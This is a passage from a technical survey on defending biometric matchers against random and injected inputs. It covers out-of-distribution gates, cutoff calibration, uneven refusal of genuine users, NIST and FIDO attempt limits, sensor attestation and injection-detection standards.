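| Score | Video frames: AUROC | Video frames accepted | Blurry photos: AUROC | Blurry photos accepted |
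|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 60.0 | 61.8% | 71.7 | 52.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 52.6 | 64.2% | 71.5 | 54.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 82.5 | 29.6% | 73.9 | 46.0% |
| Distance from the singularity | 86.7 | 22.1% | 78.3 | 39.2% |

The singularity score was the best in both tests, but it refused a fifth of good photographs to stop 78 per cent of poor ones, which no operator would accept. The results may also be slightly optimistic, because Huang and colleagues chose the layer weights and ε using outliers of the same kind as those in the test.

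These outliers are real faces, though, and are much harder than noise to separate from good photographs. Huang and colleagues also ran pictures of objects through the celebrity network. The non-faces were closest to F*, followed by low-quality faces and then good ones. Huang and colleagues give no detection rate for random pixels, which they treat as the most unfamiliar input possible and use to locate F*.

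Their account may explain why the noise images of Zhao and colleagues occupied such a tiny part of the feature space. If training barely moves the features of noise, they should stay bunched together. A gate could then protect all users by refusing everything within a small distance of the average noise feature. It should rarely reject genuine users, because the noise region hardly overlapped with anyone's samples. Neither group tested this combination.

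This gate does not protect an interface that takes feature vectors. A uniformly random vector will almost certainly be far from F*, so the gate would treat it as familiar. Such an interface needs a score that measures closeness to genuine samples, such as Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance.

### Unrecognisable faces

Unrecognisable faces show a similar pattern. In *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) blurred, shrank, rotated or partly covered 1,000 of 10,000 face images, then grouped all the images by their features. The damaged faces formed a single cluster regardless of the type of damage or the person shown, and it was more than a hundred times larger than any other. In ordinary collections of pictures, blurred images usually form one group and dark images another.

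Their score is e = 1 − ⟨f̄, f⟩, where f is the image's feature vector, scaled to length 1, and f̄ is the average direction of the cluster. If either image in a comparison scores below 0.60, the system returns "unsure" and treats the pair as different people. The cutoff came from a separate set of low-resolution faces. The score requires no retraining, and the same damaged images can be used to locate the cluster in other networks.

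Deng and colleagues found that the cluster forms early but that its centre shifts considerably during training. This is partly at odds with the idea that unfamiliar inputs stay where they started. The shift makes no practical difference as long as the operator computes the centre from the finished network and recomputes it after every update.

The gate also reduced the number of genuine users refused. The table shows the false rejection rate (FRR) at four levels of false acceptance on a difficult benchmark of photographs and video frames.

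| False acceptance rate | FRR without the gate | FRR with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17.5% | 11.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45.4% | 18.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 69.8% | 38.2% |

These figures count a genuine pair as refused if the gate turned it away. The improvement is possible because unrecognisable images of different people resemble each other. Without a gate, the matcher needs a very strict threshold to reject such pairs, and that threshold also turns away many genuine users whose images are usable. With the gate, the threshold can be looser. The benefit will be smaller where most images are good. On another set of videos, 99 per cent of frames scored above 0.8 and the gate made almost no difference.

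Like the singularity score, this score doesn't protect against random feature vectors. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to f̄, so e is close to 1 and the vector is scored as an excellent photograph.

### Outliers that resemble genuine data

Some studies use a gate for the harder task of detecting strangers. *FARE* (Kahya, Sivrikaya and colleagues, 2025) did this with a radar sensor that recorded faces from 25 centimetres away. The researchers enrolled five people and used eleven others as outliers. They first trained a network to recognise the five, then froze it and attached six small autoencoders, which learn to compress and rebuild the network's intermediate features. The autoencoders were trained only on enrolled people, so they should rebuild a stranger's features less accurately. The gate refuses an input if the total error is too large.

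The system identified the enrolled people with 99.3 per cent accuracy, and the gate had an AUROC of 96.9 per cent. With a cutoff meant to accept 95 per cent of genuine radar frames, the gate let through 19.5 per cent of strangers' frames. In a breakdown by enrolled person, the share of outliers accepted ranged from zero to 29.8 per cent.

Kahya and colleagues also tried ten existing scores on a standard network trained on the same data. Softmax confidence had an AUROC between 26 and 45 per cent, worse than guessing, so strangers tended to get higher confidence than enrolled people. The singularity score ranged from 25 to 55 per cent and Mahalanobis distance from 43 to 64 per cent. The task was to tell one human face from another, which is normally the matcher's job, so these poor results don't show how the scores would perform against random data.

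*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) suggests why such scores can fail even on very different inputs. The paper covers networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue samples or satellite photographs. Whatever all the training images have in common does not help tell the classes apart, so training gives the network no reason to represent it. The features shrink to the few directions that separate the classes, at most C − 1 for C classes. In six of the paper's eight data sets, the effective number of dimensions was close to the number of classes, although each feature vector had 2,048 entries.

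An outlier may differ from the training data mainly in the directions that training has suppressed. Mahalanobis distance magnifies small deviations there, but the constant λ limits by how much. If the remaining deviation has length r, it can add at most r²/λ to the score.

The next table shows the share of familiar images refused, averaged over the eight data sets, when the cutoff is strict enough to catch 95 per cent of outliers.

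| Gate | Outliers of a different kind | Unseen classes of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 51.3% | 73.0% |
| Energy | 52.7% | 73.9% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 35.0% | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, with the network retrained | 13.9% | 59.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance, with a general-purpose network | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The retrained network also learned to predict the information, beyond the class, that a general-purpose vision network, DINOv2, extracts from each image. Using DINOv2 itself for the gate worked far better than the retrained network on images of a different kind, such as house numbers or chest X-rays, but worse on unseen classes. A biometric system could combine both strengths by using a general-purpose network for the gate and the matcher to tell people apart. The designer should not train the general-purpose network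 further on faces alone, because Yang, Kar and colleagues found that such training brings the problem back.

None of the eight data sets was biometric. A face recognition network also learns from a single kind of image, but it has to separate thousands of people, so it should preserve more dimensions. The ArcFace network discussed earlier spreads most of the variation between people over about half of its dimensions, so any collapse in that network is much milder.

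A gate that catches difficult outliers can still miss crude ones. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested detectors on simple synthetic images that look nothing like photographs, such as a broken camera might produce. Surprisingly many detectors missed them, particularly methods that did well on natural pictures. A tester should therefore run random pixels, single colours, gradients and other artificial patterns through the gate, whatever its published benchmark results.

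Bitterwolf and colleagues also checked the benchmarks. They found that 59.5 per cent of a sample from one popular set of outlier images contained an object the classifier had been trained to recognise, so detectors were penalised for correctly accepting those images. The equivalent mistake for a face system would be a set of "non-face" pictures with people in the background.

### Setting the cutoff

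The operator can set the cutoff from genuine samples alone, without knowing what an attacker will send. These samples should be ones the network was not trained on, because its features fit its training images unusually well. In *PWLR*, for example, Jia and Wang (2026) reserve part of their in-distribution data for setting the cutoff.

Suppose the operator is willing to refuse 1 per cent of genuine samples and has 10,000 of them. The operator scores each sample for familiarity and sets the cutoff just above the 100th-lowest score. If the samples are independent and typical of later use, the true refusal rate will probably be between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. With only 500 samples, the cutoff depends on the five lowest scores, and the true rate could be from 0.3 to 2 per cent. If many samples come from the same few people, the estimate is less precise than the sample count suggests.

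The operator may not need to refuse as many as 1 per cent of genuine samples. In the calculation with 512 features, raising the cutoff from 589 to 640 would lower the refusal rate to 0.01 per cent, and random vectors, which score about 4,270, would still be far above it. Real features have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts, so the operator should set the new cutoff from genuine samples, and estimating a rate of 0.01 per cent takes well over 10,000 of them. A looser cutoff still works wherever there is a wide gap between the scores of noise and genuine data. The operator should plot both sets of scores and place the cutoff in the gap, as far from the genuine samples as possible while still rejecting the noise.

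Unlike random inputs, blurry faces and strangers' faces aren't clearly separated from genuine users' inputs, so tightening the filter to reject more of them also rejects more genuine users. An operator who only wants to stop random inputs shouldn't tighten it that far.

### Who gets refused

A refusal rate of 1 per cent is an average over all attempts. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 samples come from people with good light and recent phones, and the other 1,000 come from people with dim light or old phones. If the gate refuses 45 samples from the first group (0.5 per cent) and 55 from the second (5.5 per cent), the overall rate is 1 per cent, but it refuses the second group 11 times as often as the first.

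In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) found that out-of-distribution detectors were more sensitive to known objects under changed conditions than to new kinds of object. A biometric gate that uses such a detector may therefore reject a genuine user in a dark hallway. *Accurately Classifying Out-Of-Distribution Data in Facial Recognition* (2024) lists lighting as one source of unfamiliar face data and a different mix of gender or demographic groups as another. If the training data included few people from some group, the gate may treat that group's faces as outliers.

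Deng and colleagues list further causes, including motion blur from slow exposures, the camera's processing software, make-up, hairstyles and accessories. They also note that light interacts differently with different skin colours, so some people may be harder to recognise even before any algorithm is involved.

The researchers tested their own gate on about 402,000 images labelled by gender and ethnicity. Most images in every group scored above 0.8, so the cutoff of 0.60 almost never refused anyone. No group scored consistently lower on both networks they tried. This is encouraging, but they call the analysis preliminary. The images were easy, with an overall false rejection rate below 0.05 per cent, and only 536 of them showed Asian women. A stricter cutoff or worse light could have quite different effects.

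Retrying helps some users much more than others. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of refusal, three refusals in a row would occur one time in a million. But someone whose phone has a scratched lens will send much the same image every time, and so may be refused every time. An average refusal rate of 1 per cent could therefore mean that every user has to try again occasionally, or that one user in a hundred can never get in. The operator can tell these cases apart by recording refusals per user and per device.

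A looser cutoff for old phones would spread the refusals more evenly, but an attacker could claim to be using an old phone, so everyone would get only the protection of the loosest cutoff. It is safer to choose one cutoff that is acceptable to the worst-served group and then measure how much noise still passes. The gate should also give a reason for each refusal. A message asking for more light lets a genuine user fix the problem, although it also reveals to an attacker which check the input failed.

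## Limiting attempts and controlling who can submit data

The defences described so far reduce the chance that a single random input passes. An operator can also set a query limit, which restricts how often anyone may try, and control who can submit data. Neither measure requires retraining a model. But a query limit does little to protect a matcher that accepts many random inputs, and it can lock out genuine users.

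### The chance of success over several attempts

If each random input has a chance p of acceptance, k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The attacker's chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table gives this chance for 5 and 50 attempts, two limits that appear in official rules.

| Chance per attempt | Where this value arises | 5 attempts | 50 attempts |
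|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | Face system with a random forest, undefended | 99.9% | practically 100% |
| 0.04 | Face system with a neural network, after retraining | 18.5% | 87% |
| 0.005 | An AR that is just large enough not to round to 0.00 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 0.0001 | A common limit on the false match rate | 0.05% | 0.5% |

A limit on attempts helps only if p, the chance that a single random input is accepted, is already small. The chance of success over k attempts is then roughly k × p, so halving the number of attempts halves the risk. To keep the chance below 1 per cent over 50 attempts, an operator needs a p below about 0.0002. By the rule of three, a test of 15,000 random vectors with no acceptances would support the claim that p is that low.

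The calculation should use each user's own AR rather than the average. For the three exposed users of the random forest voice system, five attempts would almost certainly open one account, and would have a 97 per cent chance of opening the second and an 83 per cent chance of opening the third. The other 115 users hardly needed the limit.

The same arithmetic applies when someone enrols several fingers, since an input passes if it matches any of them. The FIDO Alliance calculates the combined false acceptance rate for B fingers as 1 − (1 − FAR)ᴮ, where FAR is the rate for one finger, and requires it to be at most 1 in 10,000. Five fingers at 1 in 50,000 each just meet that requirement.

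### The limits in official rules

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rules for logging in to government services. After five consecutive failures, a biometric system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must switch biometric login off. The limits rise to 10 and 100 if the system has presentation attack detection (PAD), which checks that a live person is in front of the sensor. Agencies may set lower limits.

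The cap of 50 matters more than the delay. A program that waits 30 seconds each time can use up all 50 attempts in under 23 minutes. Without a cap, the same program could make 2,880 attempts in a day, enough for a 25 per cent chance of success even if p is only 0.0001.

The NIST rules also require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better in every demographic group. Testers measure that rate with zero-effort impostors. If random inputs succeeded no more often than those impostors, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 0.5 per cent. But a classifier could pass the test and still have an AR of 0.04, which would raise that chance to 87 per cent for an attacker with access to its input.

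Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that the false match rate does not account for active impersonation. Partly for this reason, they allow biometrics only in combination with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret. An attacker therefore cannot log in with a random vector unless they have also stolen or compromised the victim's device.

The rules count consecutive failures and recommend resetting the count when the user logs in successfully. An attacker could therefore make four attempts a day against someone who logs in every day, or 1,460 a year, without the count ever reaching five. The chance of at least one attempt succeeding in that year would be about 14 per cent at a p of 0.0001 and over 99 per cent at 0.005. An operator can prevent this with a second counter that successful logins do not reset. Its limit has to allow for genuine users' failures,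 since a person who logs in ten times a day with an FRR of 5 per cent will fail about 180 times a year.

FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2026), a review draft from May, limits the chance of success over time instead of fixing one number of attempts. At the lowest certification level, the chance P after t days must satisfy

P(t) ≤ the larger of 0.017 and (24t + 16)/10,000

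For a biometric, the false acceptance rate times the number of allowed attempts must stay below this limit. A system with a rate of 1 in 10,000 may therefore allow 170 attempts in the first 6.4 days, after which the limit begins to rise, reaching 0.88 by the end of a year. Level 2 replaces 24 with 12, so the limit stays at 0.017 for 12.8 days and reaches 0.44 after a year.

The FIDO Alliance itself describes these limits as "way too lax" and says they accommodate the PIN settings of certain phones. It recommends allowing three failures without penalty, then imposing a delay of 30 seconds that doubles with each further attempt. Under that schedule, an attacker gets 17 attempts in the first 6.4 days instead of 170. Alternatively, it recommends switching off the biometric after the 16th failure and offering another method.

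FIDO's calculation assumes an attacker who brings an unlimited number of "friends" to try their own faces or fingers, and excludes malware. For an attacker who can inject data, the vendor would have to use the AR instead. At an AR of 0.04, a single attempt would exceed the limit of 0.017.

Around the time of Android 9, the Android Open Source Project's rules required a false acceptance rate of at most 0.002 per cent, or 1 in 50,000, and a delay of at least 30 seconds after five failed attempts. The project's current table of biometric classes lists the same false acceptance rate alongside a false rejection rate of 10 per cent.

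The next table shows the attacker's chance of success by the time each limit takes effect.

| Limit | Attempts | p = 0.04 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO recommendation, switch-off | 16 | 48% | 8% | 0.2% |
| NIST, without PAD | 50 | 87% | 22% | 0.5% |
| NIST, with PAD | 100 | 98% | 39% | 1.0% |
| FIDO minimum, first 6.4 days, for a false acceptance rate of 1 in 10,000 | 170 | 99.9% | 57% | 1.7% |

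Attempt counters have also failed in practice, so an operator should test the limit on the finished product.

### Which refusals should count

Under the Android rule, a failed trial counts only if the sensor captured a sample of adequate quality, so a user whose finger slips does not lose an attempt. But the rule could help an attacker if the system also has an out-of-distribution gate and does not count the inputs that the gate rejects.

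If only inputs that pass the gate count as attempts, the chance of success per counted attempt is p/g, where g is the share of random inputs that pass the gate and p is the share that pass both the gate and the matcher. The touch gate in the earlier calculation passed 17 per cent of random vectors, so with a p of 0.005, each counted attempt would have about a 2.9 per cent chance of success. Over 50 counted attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success would be 78 per cent, compared with 22 per cent if every submission counted.

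Counting every submission is safer, but a user in a dark room could then run out of attempts before the matcher received a usable picture. A reasonable compromise is to count the submissions the gate refuses against a separate, higher cap. This still limits the attacker's total submissions, and a few bad photographs do not use up the user's main allowance.

### What a limit costs genuine users

A genuine user triggers a limit by failing several times in a row. If failures were independent, k in a row would occur with probability FRRᵏ.

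| FRR | Three failures in a row | Five failures in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 30% | 1 in 37 | 1 in 412 |
| 50% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 32 |

A person who logs in ten times a day with an FRR of 30 per cent would reach a five-failure limit about every six weeks. At 50 per cent, they would reach it about every three days. Error rates near 30 per cent are realistic for touch systems that decide after a single swipe, so a five-failure limit would not suit them. At 5 per cent, the target in the NIST rules, the limit would almost never affect anyone.

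Real failures, though, cluster in certain people, as a gate's refusals do. The Android Open Source Project notes that a small percentage of people have fingerprints that are hard to recognise. Suppose 95 per cent of a system's users have an FRR of 2.6 per cent and the other 5 per cent have an FRR of 50 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent, but five failures in a row occur once in 640 logins, which is 5,000 times the rate in the table, and almost all of them happen to the users with the higher FRR.

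The consequences depend on which limit the user reaches. Under the NIST rules, a user who fails five times must wait 30 seconds. Genuine users will rarely reach the cap of 50 consecutive failures, since even someone with an FRR of 91 per cent would have only a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Those who do reach it will mostly be people whose biometric has stopped working altogether, for example because of an injury or a broken camera. More attempts would not help them, so they need another way to authenticate.

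Temoshok and colleagues require every service to offer a non-biometric alternative. The FIDO Alliance lets a device switch to such an alternative at any time without an extra delay. A strict limit on biometric attempts thus inconveniences users little if they already have a PIN and remember it.

A fallback also gives the attacker a second target, so it needs its own limit. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Rate limiting*, Android 16 and 17 tightened the limits on PINs, patterns and passwords, though users may in rare cases face long lockouts. Android Authority reports that Android 17 also does not count repeats of the same wrong PIN, so a forgetful user does not use up the allowed attempts by repeating one mistake. This exemption does not help with biometrics, because two readings of the same finger or face are almost never identical.

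### Deliberate lockout

An attacker can also use the limit to lock someone out. Submitting 50 random vectors under a victim's username disables that person's biometric login, and this works best against a matcher that rejects all 50. Locking 10,000 accounts takes 500,000 requests, which a program can easily send.

Temoshok and colleagues suggest three measures against this. The service can require a test that distinguishes people from bots before each attempt. It can lengthen the delay between attempts from 30 seconds up to an hour as the account approaches its cap. It can also check each request's network address, location, timing and browser, and treat those that do not fit the user's habits as more suspicious.

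A longer delay slows the attacker, but also the genuine user if it applies to the whole account. Location checks will inconvenience people who travel. It is better to count failures separately for each registered device. Random requests from unregistered devices then do not affect the user's own phone, and the service can refuse them without comparing any biometric data.

### Attempts spread over many accounts

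A limit on attempts per account does not stop an attacker who does not care which account they get into. The attacker can make a few attempts on one account, staying under the limit, and then move to the next. Password attackers use the same method, known as password spraying.

Durbet, Grollemund and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Security Limits in Biometrics*, calculate how large a database can grow before this becomes practical. They consider identification, in which the system compares each input with all N enrolled users. An input fails to match any of them with probability (1 − FMR)ᴺ, where FMR is the false match rate, and S inputs all fail with probability (1 − FMR)ᴺˢ. Setting this to one half gives the size at which the attacker has an even chance of getting in:

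N = ln 2 / (S × (FMR + FMR²))

The squared term comes from approximating a logarithm and hardly matters when the FMR is small. The formula gives the following critical database sizes.

| False match rate | S = 5 attempts | S = 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,400 users | 140 users |
| 1 in 50,000 | 6,900 users | 690 users |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 139,000 users | 13,900 users |

(For four attempts at 1 in 1,000,000, the paper's text puts the limit at about a million users, but its formula gives about 173,000.)

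In a system that checks one claimed identity at a time, the same sizes apply if the attacker makes S attempts on each of the N accounts, but this takes S × N requests instead of S. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the attacker needs about 6,900 login attempts for a 50% chance of success, however the attempts are divided among accounts.

An attacker who submits random inputs has a chance of success per attempt equal to the AR, so the AR should replace the FMR. If the AR is 0.005 for every user, five attempts on each of 28 accounts give an even chance of opening at least one. If it is 0.04, five attempts on each of four accounts give a better than even chance. The ArcFace cosine matcher, by contrast, would withstand this attack with any realistic number of accounts.

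The calculation assumes that an input's matches with different users are independent. If an input that matches one user tends to match many others, fewer inputs succeed against an identification system, and the attacker may need up to ln 2/FMR inputs for an even chance of success. Durbet and colleagues recommend designing for the independent case, which is more pessimistic.

A service with a million accounts and five attempts on each would need an error rate below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ to keep the attacker's chance under one half. Durbet and colleagues point out that the number of comparisons needed to confirm such a rate grows roughly in proportion to N × S, which can make confirmation with real people impossible. Confirming an AR this low is much easier, because about 21 million random vectors without an acceptance would be enough.

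The operator can also count failures across the whole service. For example, a service with 100,000 genuine logins a day and an FRR of 5 per cent sees about 5,000 failures a day, with random variation of about 70 either way. An attacker who made 6,900 attempts in one day would more than double that number. If the attacker spread the attempts over three months, the extra 77 failures a day could easily pass unnoticed. Counts per device or network address may catch a slower attack, unless the attacker has many of both.

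Requiring a registered device for every account is more reliable. An attacker must then compromise a separate phone or security key for each victim, so spreading attempts across accounts no longer saves effort. Temoshok and colleagues also recommend comparing biometrics on the user's own device, because an attack on a central server can affect more people.

Query limits do not stop an attacker who has a copy of the matcher and the data it compares against. That attacker can test random vectors on their own computer until one passes, then submit only that one. At an AR of 0.0001, the search takes about 10,000 tries on average, which a modern computer could finish in seconds. Trained models and stored templates therefore need as much protection as the login interface.

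### Limits in continuous authentication

A system that authenticates continuously makes far more decisions than a login page, so it needs a different rule for limiting attempts. At one decision a minute, it makes 480 in an eight-hour day. At an FRR of 5 per cent, a genuine user would fail 24 of them. A cap of 50 failures in total would lock the user out on the third day.

The system could instead lock after five failures in a row. If failures are independent, a user with an FRR of 5 per cent would be locked out on average about once in 7,000 working days, and one with an FRR of 30 per cent about four times in a five-day week. Basing each decision on several swipes can lower the FRR, but it gives an intruder more time before the first decision.

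Repeated checks also make the attack harder, because one accepted vector no longer provides lasting access. If the probability p of accepting a random vector is 0.04, an attacker who submits fresh random vectors has an 82 per cent chance of failing the first five decisions and triggering the lock. If p is 0.78, five failures in a row are so rare that the session could continue for days.

However, an attacker who finds an accepted vector can send it again. The system can refuse exact duplicates, since genuine readings almost never repeat, but the attacker can add a little noise to each copy. These altered copies are likely to pass too, unless the original vector is very close to the decision boundary. Repeated checks are therefore more useful when the system can also verify that each reading came from the sensor.

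If the server averages several feature vectors before deciding, a tester should average random vectors in the same way. Averages of uniform random vectors cluster around the centre of the feature space, so the attacker's success depends on whether the matcher accepts vectors there. A tester can't determine this from an ordinary measurement of the AR.

### Keeping outsiders away from the input

On a server, the first step is to allow only the operator's own software to call the feature-vector interface. On a device, the FIDO Alliance requires protection against injected or replayed biometric data, and it forbids any programming interface for injecting such data, even at its lowest level.

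The strength of the evidence behind a FIDO certificate depends on its level. At level 1, the alliance reviews the vendor's written explanation. At level 2, the protection must work entirely inside a restricted part of the device, but the laboratory only reviews design documents. Level 3 adds penetration testing, in which the laboratory tries to break in. A level 1 or 2 certificate is therefore not evidence that anyone has tried to inject data into the product.

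Under Android's architectural security test, a biometric system counts as secure only if an attacker who has taken over the phone's operating system still cannot read raw biometric data or inject synthetic data that influences the decision. To achieve this, the Android Open Source Project's *Biometrics* requires capture, enrolment and matching to happen inside a secure isolated environment. Where the hardware allows it, only that environment should be able to communicate with the sensor.

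These requirements apply to the two strongest of Android's three biometric classes. A system in the weakest class may have an insecure path from the sensor, but it can only unlock the screen, and apps cannot use it to confirm a user's identity. The rules also do not protect an app that takes its own photograph of the user and sends it to a company's server for comparison, so the company has to secure that path itself.

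The interface should return only "accepted" or "refused". This prevents hill climbing, but not random-input attacks or the query-based attack of Garcia and colleagues.

### Authenticating the sensor

When a server makes the comparison, the NIST rules require it to authenticate the sensor, or the device containing it, before the capture. All biometric data must then travel over an authenticated protected channel. A common way to verify the source of a sample works like this:

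1. The server sends the device a random number that it has never used before.
2. The sensor captures a sample and signs the sample and the number together with a private key stored in its hardware.
3. The server checks the signature against its list of known sensors and refuses the sample if the signature or the number is wrong.

A random vector from an outsider fails at the third step, before it reaches the matcher. The fresh number also prevents an attacker from replaying an old sample. But if ordinary software on the phone holds the key and does the signing, an attacker who controls the phone can get a valid signature for random data.

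Attestation, a signed statement about a device, helps the server to judge this. It may cover the device's manufacturer, the state of its software, its security features and the performance of its sensor. Temoshok and colleagues recommend but do not require checking the sensor, and they list attestation, sensor authentication and performance testing among the acceptable ways to do so.

Cameras are the weak point in these controls because many webcams and built-in cameras remain unprotected. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics consider attestation inside the camera technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. A service that required attested cameras would therefore have to refuse many genuine users, and the same ones every time. An operator can estimate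 how many users it would refuse by checking in advance how many of their devices can provide the attestation.

### What liveness checks miss

If presentation attack detection runs on the phone, an attacker can bypass it by sending data straight to the server, as with an out-of-distribution gate. If it runs on the server and examines images, it may well reject random pixels, but a realistic recording or computer-generated face is more likely to pass. If the interface accepts feature vectors, the check has no image to examine.

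The NIST rules nevertheless allow twice as many attempts for systems with PAD, because PAD reduces the risk of presentation attacks. An attacker who bypasses the sensor avoids PAD but still gets the extra attempts. At a p of 0.005, raising the limit from 50 to 100 attempts increases the chance of success from 22 to 39 per cent. An operator who cannot rule out injection should keep the lower limits of 5 and 50.

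Some liveness checks are harder to bypass because they require a response that the attacker cannot prepare in advance. The FIDO Alliance's examples are projecting coloured light onto the face in a random order and asking the user to say a phrase they have not seen before. Random pixels would not show the right colours, and an old recording would contain the wrong phrase. The server has to choose the challenge and examine the response, or an attacker can skip this check too. For remote face verification, FIDO requires vendors to document their protection against injection, but the laboratory checks only the documentation.

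### Standards for injection detection in 2026

Formal tests for injection attacks are newer than those for presentation attacks. The European standards body CEN published *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) as technical specification TS 18099. An international standard that builds on it, ISO/IEC 25456, is still a working draft. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the international standard is planned for publication in 2027 and that iBeta, a testing laboratory, has begun to offer tests against the European specification.

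ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* covers only attacks that replace the captured sample, so it appears to leave out feature vectors that an attacker submits at a later stage. It also excludes injected data that the system rejects for poor quality, as many systems would reject random pixels. A product could therefore pass the future test without anyone having measured its AR. An operator who buys such a product still needs to run the random-vector test if an attacker can reach the feature-vector interface.

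Certification under the new NIST rules has only just begun. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, has published criteria for assessing services against the 2025 guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Certificates under the previous revision remain valid, and their holders can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to switch. A current certificate may therefore not cover injection attacks, so a buyer should ask which revision it was issued under.

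Injection detection also refuses some genuine users. The European specification allows a product to refuse up to 15 per cent of them. iProov (2026), a company that sells face verification, says that its product refused 1.3 per cent in a test against that specification. If the system counts these refusals as failed attempts, they also bring users closer to the query limit. If refusals were independent, a user would be refused five times in a row about once in 13,000 logins at the permitted 15 per cent, compared with once in 3.2 million at an FRR of 5 per cent. Five refusals in a row would be more common for anyone whose camera or lighting regularly triggers the check.

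## Adding up the cost to genuine users and choosing the settings

A complete system may combine a matcher, an out-of-distribution gate and a query limit, and each turns away some genuine users. Some refusals are unavoidable, because an acceptance region small enough to exclude random vectors may also exclude some of the user's own samples. Others result from the system's design, and better engineering could remove them. To tell the two apart, the designer needs to know how well an ideal system could do.

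### The best possible acceptance region

Let p(x) be the density of the user's feature vectors and q(x) the density of other people's. Uniform noise has density 1 everywhere in the unit cube. For any acceptance region A,

FRR = 1 − ∫_A p(x) dx

FPR = ∫_A q(x) dx

AR = ∫_A 1 dx

Suppose the designer fixes the FRR and wants both of the other rates to be low. A weight w between 0 and 1 sets how much the FPR matters relative to the AR, and the quantity to minimise is

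w·FPR + (1 − w)·AR = ∫_A (w q(x) + 1 − w) dx

Each accepted point x adds p(x) to the share of genuine samples accepted and w q(x) + 1 − w to the cost. The best region contains the points that offer the most genuine samples per unit of cost:

accept x if p(x) / (w q(x) + 1 − w) ≥ t

The cutoff t is whatever value gives the chosen FRR.

No other region with the same FRR does better. To show this, let g(x) be the denominator and let B be any such region. Then p is at least t·g at points that only the best region accepts, and less than t·g at points that only B accepts. Both sets of points hold the same share of the user's samples, so the integral of g over the second set is at least as large as over the first. This is a form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, and *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) proves it for general functions in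 place of p and g.

With w = 1, the AR drops out of the rule, which then compares p(x) with q(x), as an ideal binary classifier would. Both densities are practically zero in empty parts of the cube, but their ratio can still be huge. If the user's samples vary more than other people's, p falls off more slowly than q, and the ratio grows without limit with distance from the data. Even an ideal classifier would then accept most of the empty space. This fits the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, in which the AR of a user with unusually varied samples rose towards 1.

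Any w below 1 prevents this, because the denominator can't fall below 1 − w. Where p is close to zero, the ratio is too, so the rule rejects the point. Retraining with noise approximates this rule. A training set with equal numbers of noise vectors and other people's samples corresponds to w = ½ if the noise is uniform. Beta noise replaces the constant density of 1 with its own density.

When w = 0, the rule ignores other people's samples and accepts every point where p(x) is at least t. These points form the smallest region that holds a given share of the user's samples, which statisticians call a minimum-volume set.

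### Learning a minimum-volume set

*Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) traces the idea to work by Einmahl and Mason in 1992 and Polonik in 1997. If the samples are normally distributed, the minimum-volume sets are ellipsoids, so the Gaussian one-class model described earlier has the ideal shape.

Learning such a set is much the same task as telling the user's samples from uniform noise. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) turned this link into a general method in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (2025) explains the link using the same lemma, which applies because p(x) is the ratio of the user's density to that of the noise.

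The method is less practical in high dimensions because most uniform points fall so far from the data that they help little in finding its edge, as Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott (2006) point out in *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines*. They instead draw noise from small balls around the training samples, then discard points that lie too close together. On five datasets with 2 to 20 features, SVMs trained against artificial noise consistently did better than one-class SVMs.

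Noise far from the samples still helps against random vectors, which are also far from them. Noise near the samples should help more against inputs that resemble genuine data, but it may also cause the classifier to reject more genuine users.

### Why the unavoidable cost can be tiny

Suppose a matcher is changed to accept only inputs that also fall in a set G, which contains all but a share ε of the user's samples. The FRR rises by at most ε, the FPR can't rise, and the AR is no larger than the volume of G. The smallest increase in FRR needed for a low AR therefore depends on how small G can be for a given ε.

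The next table gives the answer for a user with independent, normally distributed features, each with a mean of 0.5.

| Features | Standard deviation | User's samples left out | AR of the smallest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.1 | 1 in a million | about 10⁻¹⁶⁷ |
| 512 | 0.2 | 1 in a million | below 10⁻²⁰ |
| 27 | 0.1 | 1% | below 10⁻⁸ |
| 27 | 0.2 | 1% | 17% |
| 27 | 0.2 | 5% | 4.4% |
| 27 | 0.2 | 10% | 1.8% |
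| 27 | 0.2 | 38% | 0.1% |

With 512 features, the system refuses a negligible share of genuine attempts at either spread. With 27, it refuses almost none from a user with consistent swipes, but for a user with varied swipes, no one-class method could bring the AR down to 0.1 per cent without refusing 38 per cent of genuine attempts. Such a user needs more features, or a decision based on several swipes.

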